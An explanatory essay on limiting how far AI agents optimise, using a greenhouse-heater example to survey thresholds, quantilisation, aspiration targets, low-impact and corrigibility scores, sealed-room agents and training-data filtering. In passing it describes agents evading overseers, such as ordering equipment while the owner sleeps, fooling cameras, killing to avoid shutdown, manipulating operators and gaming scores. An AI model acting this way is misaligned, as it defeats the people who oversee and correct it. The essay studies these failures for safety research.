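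An agent has a reason to stop taking precautions once it reaches a required level of certainty. Suppose the grower accepts a 5 per cent chance of losing her seedlings over the ten nights. With the risks assumed earlier, the chance is about 13 per cent without precautions and about 4 per cent with a second heater, so an agent with enough money can buy one and stop. It has no reason to reduce the risk from the solar storm, which contributes a thousandth of a percentage point. The grower has to say which period she means, because if she meant 5 per cent a night, the agent wouldn't need the second heater.

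A threshold works if the agent tries modest plans first, because it excludes only plans that are too risky and accepts all the others, however extravagant. Taylor et al. (2016), who set out a research agenda for AI alignment, imagine a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that plan would meet the threshold. They credit Bostrom with suggesting thresholds of this kind and acknowledging the flaw. In the greenhouse, a plan with three heaters, a generator and a campaign to replace the local transformers would also pass. The grower could ask for the cheapest plan above the threshold, but then the agent would maximise savings, and might take the neighbour's heater instead of buying a second one.

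The agent might also meet the threshold by building a maximiser. According to Arbital, an agent that looks only for a good enough score could rewrite itself to seek the highest one, because its rule doesn't limit how hard it may optimise. *Mild Optimization*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, dates Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* to 2011, so the worry is at least that old. "Want" seems too strong for the simplest version of the argument, since a threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer a maximiser to any other adequate plan. But handing the job to a maximiser could still be the first adequate plan the agent finds, because it then doesn't have to work out how to do the job itself.

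Because of these problems, researchers treat mild optimisation (looking for an adequate solution and then stopping) as more than choosing a number. According to Arbital, a mild optimiser should also not hunt for every loophole in its instructions or approve of building other agents that optimise harder. Taylor et al. point out that many AI systems optimise mildly only because they can't do more, and that this becomes less reliable as they improve. Game developers already hold back computer opponents on purpose, for example by limiting how many moves ahead they search. This keeps a chess game enjoyable but makes the program worse at chess, whereas the grower wants an agent that plans competently and then stops.

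### A floor under probabilities

Yudkowsky's fictional list also contains a rule aimed directly at remote causes. The agent should ignore possibilities below some minimum probability, for which he suggests one in a million. If such a possibility still seems important enough to affect the plan, the agent should stop and report an error. An agent that can't find an adequate plan without considering extremely unlikely events has probably gone wrong somewhere.

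This limits which causes count, but by itself it takes effect late. An agent that otherwise maximises its chance of success would still buy three heaters before the risk of all of them failing at once reached the floor. The floor would save the grower little beyond the cost of preparing for a problem with the Sun.

In the greenhouse example, the solar storm has a probability of exactly one in a million per night, so whether the agent considers it depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

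| What the agent asks about | Probability | Compared with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Any power cut tonight | About 1 in 1,000 | Above |
| A storm outage within a year | About 1 in 2,700 | Above |
| A storm outage tonight | 1 in 1 million | On it |
| A storm outage in the first half of tonight | 1 in 2 million | Below |
| The heater breaking in one particular second of a 12-hour night | 1 in 4.3 million | Below |

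The last row is the most serious, because an agent that considered each second separately would ignore the most likely cause of failure. A better rule would group events that call for the same precaution and then apply the floor to the group. All the ways a heater can break would count together, and so would all the long blackouts. The agent should also keep a running total of the probabilities it has ignored, since a thousand possibilities at one in a million each add up to one in a thousand.

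A floor can also hide real dangers. If every A320 carried an agent with a floor of one in a million, all of these agents would ignore the flight-computer fault, with its invented odds of one in 10 million flights, and the fleet would still have nearly one accident a year. The rule takes no account of how bad an event would be, either. If p is the total probability of everything the agent ignores, then

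error in expected score ≤ p × (best score − worst score).

Yudkowsky's list therefore also requires scores between 0 and 1, with ordinary outcomes covering most of that range, so that ignoring a one-in-a-million event changes the expected score by at most a millionth. The limit holds only because a fire that kills the neighbours is scored as not much worse than a tray of dead seedlings. For such events the error report is more useful than the floor, because it refers them to somebody who can judge how bad they would be.

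### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation, a more precise form of mild optimisation. Her method needs a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans people would make for the same job, weighted by how often they would make them. The agent ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. It therefore tends to choose plans that are both good and normal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

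Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution. Following the definition Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives, the agent chooses plan a with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a scores above the cut-off, and 0 if it scores below,

while plans exactly at the cut-off share whatever probability is left. It follows that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was among the trusted plans.

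Suppose growers would choose among five plans for a cold week, each adding a precaution to the one before. The percentages are invented.

| Plan, from worst to best chance of success | Trusted distribution | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heater on | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also check the door | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also add a second heater | 9% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Also add a battery | 0.9999% | 9.999% | 99.99% | 0 |
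| Also rebuild the power grid | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |

The maximiser rebuilds the grid because this slightly improves the seedlings' chances. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 almost always adds a battery, and it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the one-in-a-million plan to rebuild the grid. Quantilising doesn't require a list of forbidden actions or an estimate of the damage the grid project would do. It bases the missing limit on methods on what people normally do.

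It also limits unforeseen costs. If c(a) is the cost of plan a, which is never negative and which nobody has told the agent about, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The quantiliser's expected cost is thus at most 10 times that of copying the trusted plans when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. This limit is little reassurance if the trusted plans were not safe enough to begin with. For example, if rebuilding the grid badly would cause a billion euros of damage, and copying the trusted plans carries a one-in-a-million chance of it, the expected cost of that risk is €1,000. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 could raise it to €100,000.

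Quantilisation also deals fairly well with the problem of an agent building a maximiser to do its task. If only one grower in a million would write a program that maximises survival, the quantiliser does so at most once in 10,000 times. MIRI's summary assumes that such delegation would look bizarre in the trusted distribution. That was a safe assumption about most household jobs in 2015, but many people now hand small jobs to AI agents, so a distribution of present-day plans would include a lot of delegation.

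Repeating the choice weakens the limit. An agent that draws a new plan every night for a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the grid project each time, has about a 3.6 per cent chance of choosing it at least once. The limit is weaker still for a project that takes several steps, because each step can become 1/q times as likely. With q = 0.01, a particular sequence of ten nightly choices can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was among the trusted plans, even if no single choice looks odd. Drawing one plan for all ten nights restores the original limit, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games.

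### Which plans deserve trust?

A quantiliser's safety comes mostly from the trusted distribution, and randomness alone doesn't make an agent moderate. If the five plans in the table were equally likely, an agent with q = 0.2 would rebuild the grid every time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a quantiliser with this kind of uniform distribution among the decision-makers it analyses.

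Taylor et al. consider this the main difficulty with the method. The distribution has to be safe to sample from, yet a random plan from its top 1 per cent has to be likely to solve the task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of an AI system that imitates good people. If it draws only one plan, it is very unlikely to take over the world but equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. This conflict hardly arises for the seedlings, because ordinary people keep seedlings alive all the time. Quantilisation therefore suits small tasks much better than the ambitious ones its inventors mostly had in mind.

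A rough version is also easy to build. An agent can ask a language model for n plans and carry out the best one. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the n, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times D(a). For 100 plans, this is the same limit as with q = 0.01. But the limit is relative to the model's own distribution, which nobody has shown is safe to copy. In a reply to readers, the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought describes how to train a quantiliser as an open problem.

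Carey examines when quantilisation gives a better guarantee than its alternatives. He splits true performance into the score the agent knows and a part the designer left out. He assumes that the demonstrators, whose behaviour provides the trusted distribution, lose at most k on average from the omitted part. The strategy with the best worst-case performance then depends on what that part could be.

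| What the known score leaves out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Possibly unlimited harm, but only limited good | Quantilise |
| Only limited harm, but possibly unlimited good | Maximise the known score, or copy the demonstrators |
| Possibly unlimited harm and unlimited good | Copy the demonstrators |

The greenhouse agent with a credit card belongs in the top row, because most of what the grower left out, such as fires and bills, can only make things worse. If the part left out can do no good at all, the guarantee is the quantiliser's average known score minus k/q. The best possible precautions in the greenhouse save at most €28 a night, which is 1.4 per cent of €2,000. With q = 0.01, the guarantee is better than copying only if ordinary growers cause less than about 28 cents of hidden harm a night. An agent that controls only the heater switch can't do more harm than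 ruin the trays, so it would do better either to maximise or to copy.

Carey also tried the method on three simulated games with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but its score counted only how far right it was, and an agent trained on that score stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot scored by leaning forward, and the trained agent fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The quantilisers, which learned from 380 to 3,835 recorded games, outperformed these agents on the intended measure in all three cases. They did substantially better than simple imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. The experiments are small, but they suggest that staying close to human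 behaviour provides most of the benefit, and that selecting the highest-scoring part of that behaviour adds less.

### Aiming for a target

A threshold sets no upper limit, so a plan can't fail by being too thorough. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, gives the agent a target instead. In the simplest version, the expected value of some total must equal a given number, which the project calls an aspiration. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. SatisfIA proves that if the target lies between them and the world model is correct, some plan will meet it.

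One such plan would be to toss a weighted coin and then either maximise or minimise. SatisfIA warns that an agent told to restore the Earth's earlier average temperature might then choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Its algorithm therefore looks for less extreme actions. It picks one action expected to fall short of the target and one expected to exceed it, which give expected totals E⁻ and E⁺, and chooses the second with a probability p such that

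p · E⁺ + (1 − p) · E⁻ = target.

After each step it adjusts the target to what is still possible. The project's example is a shopper who can buy one or two packs of three apples. To get five apples on average, the shopper could buy two packs with probability two thirds and one pack otherwise, but then always ends up with either three or six.

In the greenhouse, an exact target would be harmful. If the heater alone gives the seedlings a 98.6 per cent chance of surviving a night and the target is 95 per cent, the agent has to lower their chances on purpose. It could leave the heater off about one night in 27, assuming that an unheated night always kills them. SatisfIA also allows a target range, and 95 to 99 per cent would let the agent use the heater and do nothing more. Adding a second heater would raise the chance to 99.6 per cent, which is above the range and so counts as a failure. Adding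 protection against solar storms as well would also overshoot, and so, usually, would handing the job to a maximiser.

A range puts an upper limit on the required certainty and leaves the agent many acceptable plans, whereas a maximiser typically has only one. The agent can then prefer plans that change little or contain nothing unusual. But SatisfIA assumes that the rule for choosing actions is hard-coded and separate from what the agent learns. Most current agents choose actions with the same neural network that holds their knowledge, so adopting the design would mean replacing a large part of them.

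### Changing as little as possible

Some proposals limit the agent's effects on the world instead of its effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes low impact as an open problem: how to have an AI carry out a task with minimum side effects, changing as little as possible of the rest of the universe. In the greenhouse this would supply part of the missing limit on methods. A common approach compares the world after the agent's plan with the world if it had done nothing:

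score = task result − λ × difference between the two worlds,

where λ sets how much side effects count. A solar storm happens in both worlds, so the agent isn't penalised for it, but it is for ordering a generator or pestering the utility.

Taylor et al. find that the formula's main weakness is its notion of "difference". An agent that builds a house for someone changes that person's life, which is the point of the house, but the formula treats this change as a side effect. The agent could lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping the owner out. They suggest distinguishing between effects that follow from achieving the goal and other effects, although even this distinction would be imperfect. Arbital describes stranger ways to lower the measured impact, such as altering people's brains so that they don't notice what the agent did. An agent that minimises its impact as far as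 it can is still a maximiser, so Arbital proposes that it stop once the impact is low enough.

A low-impact rule leaves the grower with fewer generators, but it doesn't narrow what the agent thinks about and might even widen it. To keep side effects small, the agent has to predict them, and they could include the heater's load on the grid or what the neighbour thinks of a delivery van.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presented at a workshop in January 2026, makes low impact one of four safety scores that take priority over the task. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent has separate scores for waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. It adds these scores using weights α₁ to α₅, which decrease in that order. The task score always lies between −B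 and B.

The limit on the task score is what makes the ranking work. A lie lowers the truthfulness score from +1 to −1, which costs the agent 2α₃. The most it could gain from lower-ranked scores is α₄ from impact and 2Bα₅ from the task, and Nayebi chooses weights so that

2α₃ > α₄ + 2Bα₅.

No benefit to the seedlings can therefore justify a lie. He proves that, under a similar condition on α₁, the best policy in a one-round model is to wait for approval, keep the switch working, tell the truth and minimise impact, and only then pursue the task. If an agent has learned its scores imperfectly, the model's upper limit on the agent's chance of breaking a safety rule grows in proportion to the errors.

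In the greenhouse, the agent would propose the generator and wait for the grower to refuse. This prevents most of the harm in the earlier examples, but it leaves her order as open-ended as before. Once the safety terms are satisfied, the agent still maximises the task score, so it has a reason to read solar forecasts and may send her a new proposal every night. Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people also assumes an overseer who always switches it off when its action would be worse than doing nothing, which the grower can't do while she is asleep or on holiday.

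### Learning the limits

All these proposals require the designer to write down some limit. In a reply on the same Arbital page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the agent should learn most such limits instead. If a user says "paint all the cars pink", he would have the agent treat the sentence as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would want the cars painted effectively but would also reject plans with huge side effects, so the agent would learn to avoid such plans without anybody first defining "impact".

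Christiano gives several reasons for starting this way. Writing rules by hand has worked less well in AI than learning has. A learning problem also makes a vague philosophical question precise, because an agent either earns the reward or doesn't. And researchers can focus on whatever turns out to be hard to learn, which he regards as a question for experiments. This is persuasive for the greenhouse, where a few examples of what the grower accepts would probably teach an agent that she likes weather forecasts and dislikes surprise deliveries.

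Yudkowsky answers that the decisive experiment might come too late. A simple system may seem to learn the right limits only because its tests resemble its training, so its success would be weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave in new conditions. For example, the grower's approvals come almost entirely from quiet nights, so the agent may not be able to learn from them whether she would want a €100 generator during a magnetic storm. Yudkowsky doesn't object to pursuing both approaches at once, and Christiano says he might later want to work directly on the limits that prove hardest to learn.

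An agent can also win approval for work that only looks right, as Christiano's own comments illustrate. He recounts a conversation with the researcher Chelsea Finn about a robot that had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot. The robot then placed the block so that it looked correct to the cameras but was far away. As he remembers it, information about the robot's joints fixed the problem. A grower who judges her agent by its nightly reports could have the same problem, and she may not know what extra information to ask for.

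*Fetch The Coffee!* makes the bolder claim that an agent may acquire some limits along with its ability to understand language. The essay responds to Stuart Russell's argument about an agent rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the agent off, and the agent is able to kill that person first, its best plan includes doing it. The essay replies that a general-purpose servant must already work out whose coffee to bring, how much, and whether it may freeze the coffee to avoid spills. It would be odd if the same understanding gave sensible answers to all these questions and then allowed the servant to kill somebody on the way. Such a servant might learn that an action on one thing should mainly affect that thing. Under the order about the seedlings, this principle would keep it from interfering with the power grid, even without a rule about power grids.

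This is a good argument about what a capable agent would know. A language model that can plan a generator rental can almost certainly tell that the grower doesn't want one. But commenters on the essay point out that knowing what somebody meant is different from acting on it. An agent scored only on living seedlings could predict the grower's objection perfectly and therefore place the order while she is asleep. One commenter imagines an agent scored on satisfying requests breeding creatures that make very easy ones.

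Understanding what the grower wants is different from doing it, so an agent's correct answer about her wishes is weak evidence of what it will do with her credit card. Developers do train language-model agents to follow requests as people mean them, and that training may teach an agent both to understand what she wants and to do it. A written limit still requires both. Under "spend at most €20", the agent has to recognise that a free trial that starts charging next month counts as spending, and then turn it down.

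## Can an agent be kept from knowing or thinking about a subject?

A spending limit keeps the grower's agent from renting a generator, but the agent still knows about solar storms and may use its ten minutes a night to think about them. Some researchers would go further and keep a whole subject out of an agent's knowledge or reasoning. An agent that knows nothing about solar storms can't prepare for one, but it can't recognise one either. It is also hard to remove a subject completely, because the agent can infer it from other facts.

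### The basement and the number 333

Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* defines an epistemic exclusion as a limit that keeps an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or allows it only a restricted kind of model that is less accurate than the best possible one. In the greenhouse, a restricted model might treat the Sun as a lamp that rises, sets and warms the glass but never erupts. Ideally, the agent also wouldn't want to remove the limit. This is hard to achieve with a maximiser, which has a reason to fill any gap in its knowledge if it can do so without giving anything up.

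According to Arbital, nobody has investigated how to build an exclusion that lasts, and an obvious obstacle is that most facts are linked to many others. Suppose somebody wants an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except what is in your basement. What you keep there affects your electricity bill, your shopping and the noises on the stairs. To predict these well, the AI would probably build something that isn't technically a model of your basement but serves the same purpose.

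The greenhouse agent could do this with the Sun. Suppose its designer deletes all solar physics but leaves decades of records of long blackouts, radio failures and satellite errors. Some of these problems come in clusters, and the clusters become more and less common over a cycle of about 11 years. An agent good at finding patterns could invent a hidden quantity that explains them. It wouldn't call this quantity the Sun, but could use it to decide when to rent a generator.

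Arbital's other example is a very good mathematician who never learns whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so a traditional check called casting out nines shows that it is divisible by 9. The mathematician would therefore have to ignore this check for 333. Multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 would also show that 333 is not prime. To hide this one fact, the designer has to interfere with methods that the mathematician needs for every other number.

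Both examples are so hard because they require perfect knowledge of everything else and complete ignorance of one thing. Arbital points out that a real exclusion would have a practical purpose, which an imperfect exclusion would probably serve. The grower would be satisfied if her agent never spent money on solar storms, even if it could still answer a quiz question about them. She would also accept slightly worse predictions of power cuts. This reply is less convincing where a small failure of exclusion is enough to cause harm. For example, if the purpose is to stop an AI from manipulating its programmers, even a rough model of them might be too much.

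### Listing what is allowed

Designers can exclude only the subjects they think of. If they excluded solar storms, the agent could still consider volcanic ash, sabotage and lorries that hit power poles. An agent that maximises its chance of success will move on to the next unlikely cause of failure.

Yudkowsky's fictional list of design principles includes a rule, usually called whitelisting, that wherever part of the system draws a boundary, it should list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The greenhouse agent's list might consist of the air temperature, the heater, the door, the local forecast and whether the mains is on. Everything else is then outside its scope, including causes that nobody has thought of.

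A whitelist can also be wrong, but its mistakes are usually easier to find. If the designer leaves the door off the list, the agent may heat the greenhouse all night with the door open, and the grower can add the door the next day. A gap in a list of forbidden subjects may go unnoticed until the grower receives something unexpected, such as a generator.

The same list includes domaining, the principle that an agent should work out only what its task requires and preferably think about one subject at a time. An agent designing a molecular tool, for example, shouldn't reason about its operators at the same time. Yudkowsky's reason is that many of the threats come from reasoning across subjects. The greenhouse agent could plan to order a generator while the grower is asleep, but it would need to know about both electricity and her habits. If each search covers only one of these subjects, the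 agent is unlikely to find the plan. It is also unlikely to reason its way from the Sun to the heater, since that takes astronomy, geology and electrical engineering.

However, domaining hides useful combinations as well as dangerous ones. An agent that searches only within heating might place a running generator inside the greenhouse, because the danger of exhaust fumes belongs to another subject. Somebody also still has to decide what the task requires, which is the old problem of judging relevance. Domaining makes that problem smaller because a designer can decide once about a whole subject, instead of the agent deciding about each fact in it.

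### Leaving out other minds

Other minds are the subject that researchers most often propose to exclude. Arbital mentions AI systems that would model human minds only in a tightly restricted way. This would make it harder for them to manipulate their programmers. It would also avoid "mindcrime", the possibility that an AI could mistreat a model of a person so detailed that the model itself has experiences.

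Yudkowsky's list gives another reason to keep an agent from thinking about other minds. The agent might consider the possibility that hostile aliens built the box it runs in and will give it the worst possible score unless its plan influences its operators in a certain way. If it takes this possibility seriously, the imagined threat can change how it treats real people. Several principles on the list should make such reasoning harmless, but Yudkowsky thinks it is better for the agent not to model other minds at all. Similarly, *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, an essay that compares a correctable AI to a good tool such as a screwdriver, says that something has probably gone wrong if such an AI is reasoning about what level of simulation it is in.

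These possibilities are at least as remote as a solar storm, but ignoring them has an extra advantage. Preparing for a solar storm doesn't make one more likely, whereas another mind could make a threat precisely because the agent would respond to it. An agent that never considers such threats gives nobody a reason to make them.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a fuller case for AI that avoids modelling humans, in a post that MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* announced. Their main argument is that people can check such an AI's work independently. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and its designs for several imaginary cities look good to inspectors. If the AI knows nothing about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have produced designs that look good to them but work badly. They compare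 this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

Avoiding human models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Engineers who keep revising the AI until its designs pass inspection may also be selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when someone revises the system, not during every search for a design.

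They also worry about ordinary programming errors. If a system represents human values and a bug reverses the sign of its objective, it will pursue what people most want to avoid, whereas a puzzle solver with the same bug would presumably only solve puzzles badly. A system with accurate models of people is also close in design to one that manipulates them. And if a system cares about human values, other parties can threaten those values to control it.

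In the greenhouse example, an agent that knows nothing about people can't time an order to avoid the grower's objections, but it also can't tell that she would object. Her instruction makes sense only to somebody who knows what people usually mean by such sentences. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that without models of humans, somebody has to turn each useful task into a precise specification. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who wrote them. Modelling humans may also be the best way to perform well at some tasks.

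They conclude that developers should model humans either very well or not at all, and should decide early which to do. They think an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Developers train language models on human text, so a general agent built on one already knows a great deal about people. Avoiding human models could still suit a specialised system, such as one that controls only a heater.

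### A sealed room

An agent could also know about the outside world but have no reason to change it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a mathematical design for such an agent. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero.

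The agent tries to increase only the rewards of the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has already received those rewards, so gaining money or power outside wouldn't increase them.

This argument has a gap, because the agent has to learn where its rewards come from. It might conclude that the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, both beliefs fit all the agent's experience, so experience alone can't correct the mistake.

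Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour world models that need less memory during an episode. Each model can use unlimited memory to work out what happens between episodes, but only ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens during one. Its starting weight depends on ℓ:

weight ∝ β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

If β is one half, a model that needs 20 more cells than an otherwise similar one starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. That ratio doesn't change as long as both predict equally well. The agent plans with whichever model is most probable at the start of the episode.

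A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and computing afterwards what happened there. A model in which this episode's rewards depend on outside events has to track those events while it calculates the rewards, which should take more memory. The memory penalty therefore favours models in which the agent has no reason to interfere outside.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's own actions caused during the same episode. They prove that

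P(from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes. The mentor is more likely to take over when the agent expects to learn a lot from it, but the probability of a takeover falls towards zero over time. The safety result depends on several conditions.

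| What the result needs | How well this holds |
|---|---|
| The agent considers the true model of the world and of the mentor from the start | Requires simulating the whole world along with many alternatives, so nobody can run the agent |
| Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model | Plausible, with only indirect evidence |
| No information leaves the room while the door is shut | Depends on the construction of the room |
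| Nothing has tampered with the computer | A flipped bit in the wrong place could break this |
| The memory penalty is severe enough | The theorem gives no value for β |
| The agent has had enough episodes | The theorem gives no number |

The indirect evidence for the memory condition comes from a public leaderboard of learning programs. Among programs that scored above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test the comparison the proof needs.

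Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for the period before the agent settles on a benign model. They expect the agent to learn quickly that its rewards stop when the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

The design keeps the agent from aiming to influence the outside world, but not from knowing about it. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists. The agent would also have a strong reason to understand the operator, because the operator's judgement determines its rewards. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has a reason to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. This problem led Kumar and Garrabrant to avoid human models.

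The grower couldn't use the design to run her heater, because an agent that controls a heater all night isn't sealed off from the greenhouse. She could ask a sealed agent for a written plan and carry it out herself. That agent would have no reason to interfere with the local transformers, but it might still write three pages about magnetic storms if the operator rewarded thoroughness.

### Removing a subject from the training data

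A more practical way to exclude a subject from a language model is to delete texts about it before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

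Their filter starts with a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version deletes every document that contains at least two of them, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviews the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restores those that seem harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

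The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer to a question separately. They did better on multiple-choice questions, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Tests of unrelated knowledge showed no loss. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

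The filtered models could still use information on the filtered subject when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another model, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the summary. A greenhouse agent whose developer had deleted every text about solar storms from its training data could therefore still learn about them from a space-weather site and use what it read the same night. For the grower, a list of permitted websites would probably matter more than the filter.

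O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. This made models worse at using the summaries too, so it comes closer to keeping a model from thinking about a subject. But further training on ordinary encyclopedia text soon undid it. Combining it with filtering helped in several tests, though no combination withstood both retraining and a prompt that contained the answer. Mixing false biology into the training data often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

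Filtering whole documents leaves stray passages about the unwanted subject behind. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. They therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medical knowledge while trying to preserve the rest of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical words stayed in the training text but the model was not trained to predict them, and in another, a blank marker replaced them.

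Replacing the medical tokens made the largest model only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents made it only as good as one trained with about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models.

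*DETER* (2026) describes a more aggressive method, which pushes the model away from medical knowledge during training instead of only withholding texts. The paper used models of up to about one billion parameters and cautions that the trends may not hold for dangerous knowledge, other subjects or larger models. The same caution applies to much of the evidence on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models, but they tested factual knowledge with set questions and didn't train the models to act as agents.

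Most of these tests also measure how well a model resists attempts to restore the knowledge. This matters when anyone can download and retrain a model, but the grower isn't trying to teach her agent astronomy. She needs to know whether the agent will return to the subject while it works, and the test with the summaries is the most relevant.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Spending too much effort on unlikely causes seems more like a general tendency. If so, filtering out astronomy would change which unlikely causes the agent considers on a quiet night without reducing the effort it spends on them.

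### Scattered hints

Even a perfect filter might leave enough clues for a model to work out what is missing. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests this ability in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models. In one experiment, researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, giving distances and directions to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added noise to the distances, and no single statement identified a city.

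The trained model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and could answer questions about its country and local food. In other experiments, models that had seen only the results of coin flips could say whether a coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write its definition. They did this without writing out any reasoning that a person could check. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, which suggests that the trained model had combined the clues during training.

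The results were unreliable, particularly for the smaller model and for complicated patterns, and it failed completely on some functions. The Paris experiment also differs from filtering because GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, while a model trained without texts about solar storms would have to come up with the idea of them from their effects. The clues were also unusually concentrated, since the extra training consisted of almost nothing else.

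Later studies found other ways models go beyond the texts they learn from. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained to make risky choices could sometimes describe themselves as risk-takers without being told this. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names also behaved in other ways as if it were living in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. These results weaken the assumption that a model learns only what its training texts state, but none shows a model rebuilding a whole subject that a filter had removed.

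The filtering experiments test that more directly, and their results are fairly reassuring. O'Brien and colleagues left more than 91 per cent of the documents in place, including many about ordinary biology, and their models still didn't work out the missing facts well enough to beat chance on the harder questions. Larger models might, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on, which suggests that more capable models are better at combining clues. Rathi and Radford found that filtering also becomes more effective in larger models, but their largest was tiny by current standards. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in the models that now run general agents.

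### What an ignorant agent misses

Not knowing about solar storms does almost no harm to an agent's work in the greenhouse. It would do much more harm in the tractor or the flight computer that solar activity did affect. An agent there might anticipate the failure too late or attribute it to the wrong part. The designer has to judge the potential harm beforehand, because an agent that doesn't know about a subject can't report that the subject has become important.

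Ignorance can also keep an agent from seeing the harm it does. An agent that knows nothing about exhaust fumes has no reason to keep a generator outdoors, and one that knows nothing about people can't foresee that a neighbour will object to the noise. Impact penalties and requests for approval offer little protection, because the agent can't count or mention an effect it can't predict. Knowledge that prevents damage is worth far more to the grower than anything she gains by keeping the agent ignorant of the Sun.

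Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. Earlier work on toxic language had suggested that a model needs to know a subject to respond to it properly, for example by refusing a dangerous request, because models that had seen less toxic language were sometimes harder to train to refuse. A model apparently needs much less knowledge to recognise a subject than to answer questions about it, so a limited agent could pass unfamiliar matters to somebody else. This works for a question that contains medical words, but the greenhouse agent might not recognise an approaching solar storm, because it might detect only a flicker in the mains.

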